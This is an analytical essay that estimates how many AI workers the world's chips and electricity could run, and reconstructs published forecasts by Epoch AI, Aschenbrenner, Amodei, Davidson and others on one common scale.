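The author also estimates that AI would need about 11,000 TWh a year to do half the world's work by 2030, at 15 million tokens per workday. Assuming the world adds 1,000 TWh of yearly generation each year for four years, the author concludes that average use would have to stay around 10 million tokens per workday. But scaling in proportion, the 4,000 TWh added would support only about 5.5 million, and AI would still take all the new electricity. The calculation holds chip efficiency constant, so more efficient chips would ease this limit.

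### How many workers the power supply allows

One gigawatt supplies 24 million kWh a day, enough for about 10 million workers if each uses 2.5 kWh per workday, or 480,000 if each uses 50 kWh.

All the AI chips sold through 2025 would need 30 gigawatts, which is a reasonable starting point. For 2030, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the IEA counts 120 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, with another 120 due by the end of the decade, 75% of it for AI. Adding those 90 gigawatts of new AI capacity to the 30 gives about 120 for AI. Other projections are higher. Ostrovsky writes that AI data centers in the United States alone could reach 100 gigawatts by then if the trend continues. The New Indian Express' *Global data centre electricity consumption to reach 565TWh in 2026, says Gartner* reports that the research firm Gartner expects data centers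 of all kinds to need 290 gigawatts.

The table gives the number of workers on eight-hour days if all the power went to running them, at today's efficiency.

| Power supply | 2.5 kWh (Epoch) | 12 kWh (10^15 FLOP/s, full utilization) | 20 kWh (forum analysis) | 50 kWh (10^15 FLOP/s, OpenAI's utilization) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW, AI chips sold through 2025 | 290 million | 60 million | 36 million | 14 million |
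| 120 GW, AI data centers in 2030 | 1.2 billion | 240 million | 140 million | 58 million |
| 3,300 GW, all the world's electricity in 2025 | 31 billion | 6.5 billion | 3.9 billion | 1.6 billion |

Data centers don't draw their full capacity all the time. Running 240 gigawatts continuously would use about 2,100 TWh a year, but the IEA expects data centers to use only 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Apart from the forum's 20 kWh, the figures per worker also assume maximum rated power, so dividing capacity by them is consistent. The bottom row instead starts from electricity the world actually used. If chips draw half their rated power on average, its counts based on rated power could be about twice as high.

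The price of electricity would hardly limit these numbers. At 6 cents per kWh, even the 50 kWh workday costs only $3. An H100-equivalent that OpenAI rents for about $10,000 a year would use less than $800 of electricity.

Getting enough power to the chips is harder. Developers have planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland that need far more power than the grids can now supply, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build them all, Asianet Newsable reports. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power plants, according to Tom's Hardware.

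Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably find enough power, because companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for the electricity. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Data centers could also free 76 gigawatts of existing capacity by cutting 0.25% of their yearly consumption when demand on the grid peaks, although the technical problems are significant.

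Chips will also become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year, which would nearly quadruple the number of workers per gigawatt in four years. At that rate, an H100-equivalent would still take about 13 years to go from 1,500 watts to the brain's 20.

At today's efficiency, matching the work of all 3.5 billion employed people at 50 kWh per workday would take about 7,300 gigawatts, more than twice the world's electricity use. At 2.5 kWh, it would take about 365 gigawatts, three times the AI capacity expected in 2030. The lower figure would apply only if GPT-5 could do all of their work.

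## How falling costs and a growing chip stock change the count

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers describes OpenAI's chips and GPT-5 in October 2025. OpenAI has since added chips and replaced GPT-5, so the number is already out of date. Four trends change it:

- Chip makers sell more chips.
- Each new chip can produce more tokens.
- Newer models need less computation per token to reach a given level of ability.
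- Models use more tokens on each task.

The first three raise the number of workers and the fourth lowers it:

growth in workers = growth in chips × growth in output per chip × fall in computation per token ÷ growth in tokens per task

Suppose that in a year the number of chips doubles, each chip does 1.5 times as much computation, and each token takes a quarter as much computation to produce. If models also use twice as many tokens per task, the number of workers grows 2 × 1.5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6-fold.

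### More chips and better chips

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, with a factor of 1.65 from more chips and 1.35 from better ones. The stock has grown faster so far. It tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts its growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Chips are still increasing in both number and power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

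The number of AI workers that the chips can run depends mainly on how many tokens they can produce. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size and requests of fixed length. Arithmetic performance grows 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two limits growth in the long run. Li's later figures for the year to mid-2026 were 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power and 4.6-fold for agentic inference. The 3.4-fold rate lies between them, so it is still reasonable to use.

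Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that demand grows about tenfold a year, because both Google's token total and Exponential View's worldwide estimate grew that fast. Growth appears slower in more recent company figures, at about fourfold a year for Google's total up to May 2026 and sixfold for OpenAI's API traffic up to April. Even these rates exceed the growth in capacity, though many of the extra tokens may come from small models that need little computing power.

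When demand for chips outgrows supply, they become more expensive to rent. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. The chips could still run the same number of workers, but each worker would cost more, and other customers would have to give up their chips.

### What happens to the cost of a given ability

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of AI models from April 2023 to March 2025. It found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

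In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, then kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For a fixed score, the cost fell about 5-fold a year on difficult science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. It also fell about 5-fold a year on software problems, but this estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

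The cost of running whichever model had the best score at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers a later period, January 2025 to July 2026, and the whole market instead of its cheapest models. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability built from 4,605 benchmark scores. At a fixed level of ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The price of a given model fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline at fixed ability came from new models that were more capable than existing ones but cost about the same.

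Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's result doesn't contradict that finding, because it relies on a single measurement of token use and because Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

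| Study | What it measures | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark with the best model of the time | 3- to 18-fold rise |
| Zhu | Price per token at a fixed ability, whole market | 1.7-fold fall |
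| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing tasks | 13-fold fall |

### Why these results are compatible

The cost of achieving a given score can fall while the cost of running the best model rises. Suppose the best model of one year scores 60% on a test and costs $10 to run. A year later, a new model scores 60% for $1, a tenth of the earlier cost, while the new best model scores 80% and costs $50, five times as much as the previous best.

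The cost of a task can fall more slowly than the price per token. If the price per token falls 20-fold but the model uses four times as many tokens for each task, the task becomes only five times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's.

How fast costs fall depends even more on how recently models reached an ability. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest group of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An ability seems to get cheaper quickly when it is new, then more slowly. A study of the newest abilities will therefore find a much faster fall than one that covers the whole market.

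The period matters too, since Zhu's price index didn't fall between January and July 2026. That may partly reflect higher chip rental costs. If sellers passed on a 30% increase in those costs and the price of a given ability still stayed the same, that ability must have needed about a quarter less computation.

Lower profits may also account for part of a fall in price. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition keeps their prices close to cost. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they were left with a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This is the best rate for projecting the number of workers, because the growth in chip capacity already includes better hardware.

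### Two years from 7 million workers

If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would rise to about 80 million by October 2027 (7 million × 3.4 × 3.4). At Li's two rates, the count would be 47 million or 148 million. The table also accounts for different rates of decline in the cost of an hour's work.

| Yearly fall in cost | Workers after two years |
|---|---|
| none | 80 million |
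| 3-fold (better algorithms only) | 730 million |
| 5-fold | 2 billion |
| 10-fold | 8 billion |

The last two rows are probably too high even if prices fall that fast, because they count better hardware twice, once in the growth of capacity and again in the fall in price. The second row avoids this and still gives about a hundred times as many workers as in 2025.

In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the chips being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The count in the second row covers only OpenAI, but it is several times the American workforce.

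All these workers would have only GPT-5's abilities, because the calculation holds ability fixed while the cost falls. Eight billion of them would be more than twice the number of people with jobs, and they would probably run out of suitable work long before reaching that number.

### Workers at the newest level of ability

The count for the newest model in 2027 could be much lower. At the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the cost of an hour's work by the best model rises threefold a year. At that rate, the chips that could run 80 million GPT-5-level workers could run about 9 million workers at the newest level. If the cost rose 18-fold a year, they could run about 250,000, far fewer than the 7 million in 2025.

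The lower number is probably too pessimistic, because Redwood Research found that leading models haven't become more expensive relative to people. Progress was as fast when Redwood counted only tasks that models completed below a set fraction of the human cost. If the cost per human-hour stays constant, the newest model could supply about 80 million workers, as many as in the first row of the table. But Redwood warns that the long tasks models complete are likely to be the relatively cheap ones, so harder tasks may cost more.

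Current evidence suggests that even the newest models could not fully replace employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Publications*.

### From the first human-level system to many

The first AI that can do everything a remote worker does may be very expensive to run. *Counting AGIs* argues that having only a few such systems would at first leave the world virtually unchanged. A hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the American workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

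The time between those two situations depends on how quickly the number of workers grows. Suppose the available chips can run only 10,000 copies of the first system. Reaching 100 million would take a 10,000-fold increase. The table shows how long this would take at two rates of growth in chip capacity. The slower rate, 1.85-fold a year, is a rough estimate of what the electricity supply will allow.

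| Yearly fall in computation per hour of work | Capacity grows 3.4-fold a year | Capacity grows 1.85-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | 4 years | 5.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 31-fold | 2 years | 2.3 years |

If the chips could run a million copies at the start, every interval in the table would be half as long.

### Reasons to expect a short interval

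Human-level ability would be new, and the cost of new abilities has fallen fastest. For example, the cost of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year. Another analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, implies that the cost of reaching a given coding score falls 64-fold a year. If either rate applied to human-level work, the number of workers could grow 10,000-fold in about two years, even with slower growth in chips.

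The AI workers could also speed up the decline in costs. AI 2027 assumes they do, with its leading company's best model shrinking from 10 trillion parameters in the second quarter of 2027 to 2 trillion in the fourth. The company uses better algorithms and distillation, or training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one can do.

A fivefold reduction in half a year equals 25-fold a year, which is within the range of past falls in cost for new abilities. At a threefold yearly rate, the same reduction would take about a year and a half. But the past falls were for a fixed level of ability, while AI 2027's model also becomes far more capable as it shrinks. The forecast therefore requires much more progress than the change in model size suggests. It is easier to believe that a company could make the first human-level model five times smaller within a year without making it more capable.

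Epoch AI points out that millions of AI workers could learn from their work and share what they learned, so they might acquire missing skills much faster than people do.

### Reasons to expect a long interval

Some of the cost may be hard to remove. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Toby Ord, agrees with him that harder tasks often require more steps. A smaller model makes each step cheaper, but the AI worker still has to read documents, run tests and respond to the results. If the first human-level system is expensive because its work takes many steps, its cost may fall more slowly than the cost of answering a test question.

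Benchmarks may also exaggerate how fast costs fall. A developer can train a small model to match a larger model's benchmark score without making it as useful. Of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check, six had results consistent with models having seen the questions during training. Excluding those six reduces the estimated price decline from about 40% a year to 29%, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

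The supply of chips may not keep growing 3.4-fold a year either. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, made by precisely connecting stacked memory chips. According to AI 2027, manufacturers expanded production of this memory 2.5-fold in 2024, but SK Hynix, the largest, then expected demand to grow only 1.6-fold a year. AI 2027 forecasts that the supply of both this memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processors will grow 1.65-fold a year. It also forecasts that a shortage of silicon wafers will slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. Memory especially limits AI workers because they have to keep long contexts available.

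Power could limit growth even more. The IEA's figures imply that the power supply for AI will grow only about fourfold by 2030. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, computing capacity would grow about 21-fold in five years, or 1.85-fold a year, the rate in the table. The present trend of 3.4-fold growth a year would multiply capacity by about 450 over the same period. Companies could build power plants faster than the IEA expects, but sustaining that trend would take about 20 times as much power as its figures allow.

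Money is also a limit. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's output. OpenAI has increased its computing power about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if the two largest users start with 20% of the total and grow fourfold a year while the total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep that pace only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

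A large number of human-level workers might do that, but a few thousand that each took a lot of computation to run probably couldn't. In the early years, the count would therefore depend mainly on how quickly developers reduced the computation the system needed. The shortage of power would delay the hundred-millionth worker by only about seven months if they cut that computation tenfold a year, but by more than seven years if they made no such cuts.

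## The published estimates on one scale

Some well-known counts of AI workers combine several of these methods or lack a full calculation. Reconstructing them puts them on the same scale as the others and helps explain why the estimates differ by a factor of thousands.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. He had recently left OpenAI, and he expected developers to be able to run perhaps 100 million such researchers, day and night. His notes give three inputs:

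- tens of millions of A100-equivalents, at about $1 an hour each
- GPT-4 Turbo's price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so that $1 buys about 33,000 tokens
- a human thinking speed of 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour

He puts the fleet's output at about a trillion tokens an hour, which implies 30 million GPUs. At 6,000 tokens an hour per person, that output equals the work of 167 million people. He rounds this up to 200 million, then halves it to 100 million to leave GPUs for experiments and training. Without the rounding, the answer would be 83 million. He says the exact numbers matter little beyond "a simple plausibility demonstration."

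The fleet of 30 million A100s is a reasonable guess. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so the fleet is equivalent to about 10 million H100s, six times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's computing power keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass that level during 2027.

He also assumes that the best models' price per token stays roughly flat, because better algorithms offset the cost of running larger models. That has held up well. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 per million tokens, and the latest version of GPT-6 Astra costs $40.

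But the price understates the chips' output. It implies about 28 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's fleet in 2025 imply about 460. Some of the gap is profit, and some arises because GPT-5 takes little compute to run.

The weakest input is the thinking speed of 75 words a minute, a fifth of the usual 380. At 380 words a minute, half the fleet would match about 17 million people instead of 83 million. If the AI used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human-hour, as GPT-5 does for software work, half the fleet would match only 500,000 to 5 million people. Aschenbrenner argues that his calculation already allows for longer reasoning because it measures each person's work in tokens, but that is true only if the AI needs no more tokens than a person does.

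Usage since then also suggests that the conversion is a poor fit for today's AI. His fleet would generate 24 trillion tokens a day. Exponential View's estimate and the eight-to-one ratio of input to output tokens imply that the world's models were already generating about 49 trillion a day in early 2026. At 6,000 tokens an hour, that would equal 340 million people working around the clock, far more than the evidence on finished work supports. Many of those tokens came from small models, so this doesn't refute a forecast about AI researchers.

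He adds that developers could run 1 million copies at 100 times human speed, citing Steinhardt's rule for trading copies for speed. This seems to be a mistake. A million copies at that speed would do as much work as the original 100 million people, but under the rule, speeding copies up reduces total output. He assumes the copies start at five times human speed, so 100 million people's work takes 20 million copies. Making those 20 times faster would leave about 220,000 copies, enough to do the work of 22 million people.

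He further predicts 100 million researchers working at 100 times human speed, which would equal 10 billion people working at human speed. This prediction relies on the first AI researchers finding ways to run models 10 to 100 times faster. As a precedent, he cites Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came out a year after the original GPT-4 and ran about ten times faster with similar reasoning scores.

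### Amodei's millions of instances

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, repeats a description of "powerful AI" that he published in October 2024. This AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, which he says matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027, and each instance works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

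He explains only the speed. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, which *Counting AGIs* quotes, he says that models can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. Larger models are slower and newer chips are faster, and he says the two effects had roughly canceled out up to then. He gives no calculation for the number of instances or for its link to clusters in 2027.

Assuming 500 words a page, a model that writes a page in 20 seconds produces 1,500 words a minute. That is about 30 times as fast as a person types but only four times as fast as a person thinks. The range of 10 to 100 times therefore compares models with people reading and typing.

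The training-run method gives some support for "millions." *Counting AGIs* projects that the largest training run of 2027 will use 16 times as much computation as that of 2025. Under the square-root rule, its chips could run four times as many copies, or nearly 5 million at human thinking speed. At ten times that speed, they could run fewer than 500,000, even if their total output didn't fall. Running several million at ten times human speed would require a model that uses about a tenth of the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model might use that little, but a hundredfold speed would be much harder to reach.

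Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses. He says AIs can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but he gives the country ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He uses these numbers to convey a danger, and they are too inconsistent to serve as an estimate.

### Davidson's spoken estimate

Other widely cited estimates are 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing ten words a second, followed by 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. *Counting AGIs* attributes them to Tom Davidson in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023).

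He had already made the calculation that April, in the post on Cotra and Piper's blog that predicts a 100,000-fold larger workforce. In the post he used a speed of ten tokens a second. In the interview he used ten words a second, which is about 13 tokens, and at that speed GPT-4's training chips could run only about 225,000 copies.

Davidson assumes that each later model has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the one before, so by the square-root rule its training chips can run ten times as many copies. He also assumes that GPT-6 is as good at AI research as an average OpenAI researcher, and that each token is worth a tenth of a second of that person's thought. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 matches human speed.

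His assumptions imply that GPT-5 would use 10 trillion FLOP per token, but Epoch AI estimates 100 to 600 billion. At ten tokens a second, OpenAI's inference fleet could run about 22 million copies of GPT-5, seven times as many as he predicted. That fleet isn't the same as the chips that trained GPT-5, but a model that needs so much less compute per token would account for a large difference.

### 6.8 million digital employees

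A March 2026 analysis, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, defines a digital employee as an agent that works 160 hours a month and writes 100 tokens a second throughout. Its headline estimate, based on a count of GPUs, is 6.8 million digital employees. It assumes that the world has the equivalent of 6 million H200s, which are H100s with more memory, and uses 60% of them for inference. Eight H200s together write 1,500 tokens a second at 50% utilization, enough for 15 digital employees.

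The analysis also divides the industry's yearly revenue of about $90 billion by the cost of an employee's tokens. At $15 per million tokens, 160 hours of writing costs $864 a month, so the revenue would pay for 8.7 million employees. More expensive models give 5.2 million, and the analysis's chosen estimate is about 8 million. A third calculation divides 10 gigawatts of electric power by 650 watts per employee, which gives 15.4 million.

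The estimates of 6.8 million and 8 million are close only because they use different units. The GPU method counts agents running at the same moment, while the revenue method counts 160-hour months of work. Running day and night, 6.8 million agents could work as many hours as about 31 million employees who each work 160 hours a month, nearly four times as many as the revenue would pay for.

The GPU-based estimate is probably too low for two other reasons. Epoch AI's total for January 2026 was 15 million H100-equivalents, 2.5 times the number the analysis uses. Real agents also average fewer than 100 tokens a second. A coding agent that writes 40 tokens a second for 41% of its session averages 16, so the same GPUs could serve about six times as many agents. On the other hand, the analysis assumes that input uses no GPU capacity, although reading the KV cache takes memory bandwidth.

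According to the analysis, each agent could produce 10 to 100 times as much code or text as a person working without AI, so the 6.8 million agents would equal 68 to 680 million people. The analysis gives no derivation for that multiplier. It projects that agents would be no faster than people at work that involves clicking through ordinary software, because they succeed about as often but take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

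It projects 72 billion digital employees in 2035, but its table shows the number of GPUs growing 60-fold and model efficiency 52-fold, which would give only 21 billion.

### The comparison

The table converts each estimate to the equivalent number of people working eight hours a day, by multiplying the number of copies by their speed and then by three. Speeds are relative to each source's own idea of human speed, except AI 2027's, which uses the thinking rate.

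| Estimate | Whose chips | Target year | Assumed ability | Method | Copies | Speed | Workers on eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky (2022) | one developer's training chips | about 2036 | any remote job | training run | 300 million | 1× | 900 million |
| Steinhardt (2023) | one developer's training chips | 2030 | above human at coding and math | training run | 1.8 million | 5× | 27 million |
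| Davidson, GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4's training chips | 2023 | GPT-4's | training run | 300,000 | | |
| Davidson, GPT-6 (2023) | GPT-6's training chips | | average OpenAI researcher | training run | 30 million | 1× | 90 million |
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | half of a large fleet | 2027 | AI researcher | token price and thinking speed | 100 million | 1× | 300 million |
| Amodei (2024, 2026) | one developer's training chips | about 2027 | above Nobel Prize winners | not given | millions | 10–100× | at least 60 million |
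| AI 2027 (2025) | 6% of the leading company's computing power | late 2027 | far above any human researcher | memory and bandwidth | 600,000 | 51× | 92 million |
| Epoch AI, tokens (2025) | OpenAI's inference fleet | 2025 | tasks GPT-5 can do | thinking rate and timed tasks | | | 7 million |
| Epoch AI, brain division (2025) | OpenAI's inference fleet | 2025 | any mental task | brain computation | 100,000 | 1× | 300,000 |
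| caseymilkweed | all Nvidia AI chips | end of 2024 | research tasks AI can do | cost of timed tasks | 8 million | 1× | 24 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, GPUs (2026) | the world's inference chips | 2026 | long tasks without supervision | tokens per GPU | 6.8 million | 1× | 20 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, revenue (2026) | whatever current revenue pays for | 2026 | long tasks without supervision | revenue and token price | | | 5 million |

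Amodei's "millions" means at least two million, and two million copies running 24 hours a day at ten times human speed do the work of 60 million people working eight hours a day. The revenue estimate falls from 8 million to 5 million when converted because it counts employees who take weekends off, while the table counts eight hours of work every day.

### Changing one factor at a time

We start from Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million AI workers because it includes all the necessary inputs. It uses 480,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 12% utilization, with medians of about 530 billion FLOP per token and about 340,000 tokens per human-hour of work. Each row below changes one of these inputs and keeps the rest.

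| Change | Workers | Multiple of 7 million |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's chips at the time (1.1 million) | 16 million | 2.3 |
| All the AI chips sold worldwide by then (16 million) | 230 million | 33 |
| 5% utilization | 2.9 million | 0.4 |
| 30% utilization | 17 million | 2.5 |
| 100 billion FLOP per token | 37 million | 5.3 |
| 600 billion FLOP per token | 6.2 million | 0.9 |
| 6,000 tokens per human-hour (Aschenbrenner) | 400 million | 56 |
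| 30,000 tokens per human-hour (thinking rate) | 80 million | 11 |
| 1 million tokens per human-hour | 2.4 million | 0.3 |
| People who work around the clock | 2.3 million | 0.3 |
| People who work 2,000 hours a year | 10 million | 1.5 |

Tokens per human-hour and the choice of chips affect the estimate most. Taking the most favorable value of every factor gives about 250 billion workers, and taking the least favorable gives about 290,000. Nobody has published the higher number, but every input used to reach it has a source.

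### Different chips, similar workers

Much of the spread among the estimates comes from different assumptions about the chips. Five of the estimates include or imply a figure for how much useful computation the chips do, so we can also calculate how much computation each allows for an eight-hour workday.

| Estimate | Useful FLOP/s | FLOP per workday | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, brain division | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 300,000 |
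| Epoch AI, tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 7 million |
| Steinhardt | 1.6 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^18 | 27 million |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | 3 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 90 million |
| Karnofsky | 3.2 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 900 million |

The estimated number of workers varies 3,000-fold across the estimates, but the computation assumed per workday varies only about 20-fold. Karnofsky's count is about 130 times Epoch AI's, even though he allows each worker twice as much computation, because he assumes a developer with about 270 times as much computing power. The two estimates hardly conflict, since Epoch AI's is for OpenAI in 2025 and Karnofsky's is for an imagined company in 2036.

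But forecasters don't know how much computing power a workday takes to within a factor of 20, because Karnofsky's figure depends on estimates of the brain's computing power, which are much more uncertain than that, and Epoch's figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do.

### Where the forecasters disagree

These estimates use different companies, years, working hours and levels of required ability, so forecasters could agree on every fact about AI and still get different counts. The estimates also differ in their assumptions about how AI works, and evidence could settle those differences.

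The estimates differ most on how many tokens an hour of human work takes. Half of Aschenbrenner's fleet would generate 12 trillion tokens a day, fewer than the 19 trillion Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025. He still gets about 40 times as many workers, because he assumes 6,000 tokens per human-hour, while Epoch's median implies 340,000. His figure is for future AI researchers and Epoch's is for GPT-5, so both could be right if future models need far fewer tokens. But the first human-level models will probably reason at length, so his figure looks much too low.

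Davidson and Aschenbrenner also disagree about the cost of a token. In Davidson's calculation it rises tenfold with each generation, or 100-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-6, while in Aschenbrenner's it stays flat. So far, GPT-5's small size and the price of GPT-6 Astra support Aschenbrenner's view.

The estimates also differ on how much total output is lost when AIs run faster. Davidson writes that OpenAI could swap 10 million AIs at human speed for 100,000 that think 100 times faster, with no loss of output. Under Steinhardt's rule, only 10,000 could run at that speed, and measurements on Nvidia's chips suggest that the losses are larger still. Davidson's figures are therefore more reliable as totals of human-speed work than as numbers of very fast researchers.

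Data on tokens per workday would narrow the range most. The forum analysis of AI's electricity needs, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, proposes tracking whether future systems can keep average use between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens per workday. Aschenbrenner assumes 48,000 tokens per workday, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the forum's includes text that models reread. At 20 million tokens per workday, his 12 trillion tokens a day would supply about 600,000 workers.
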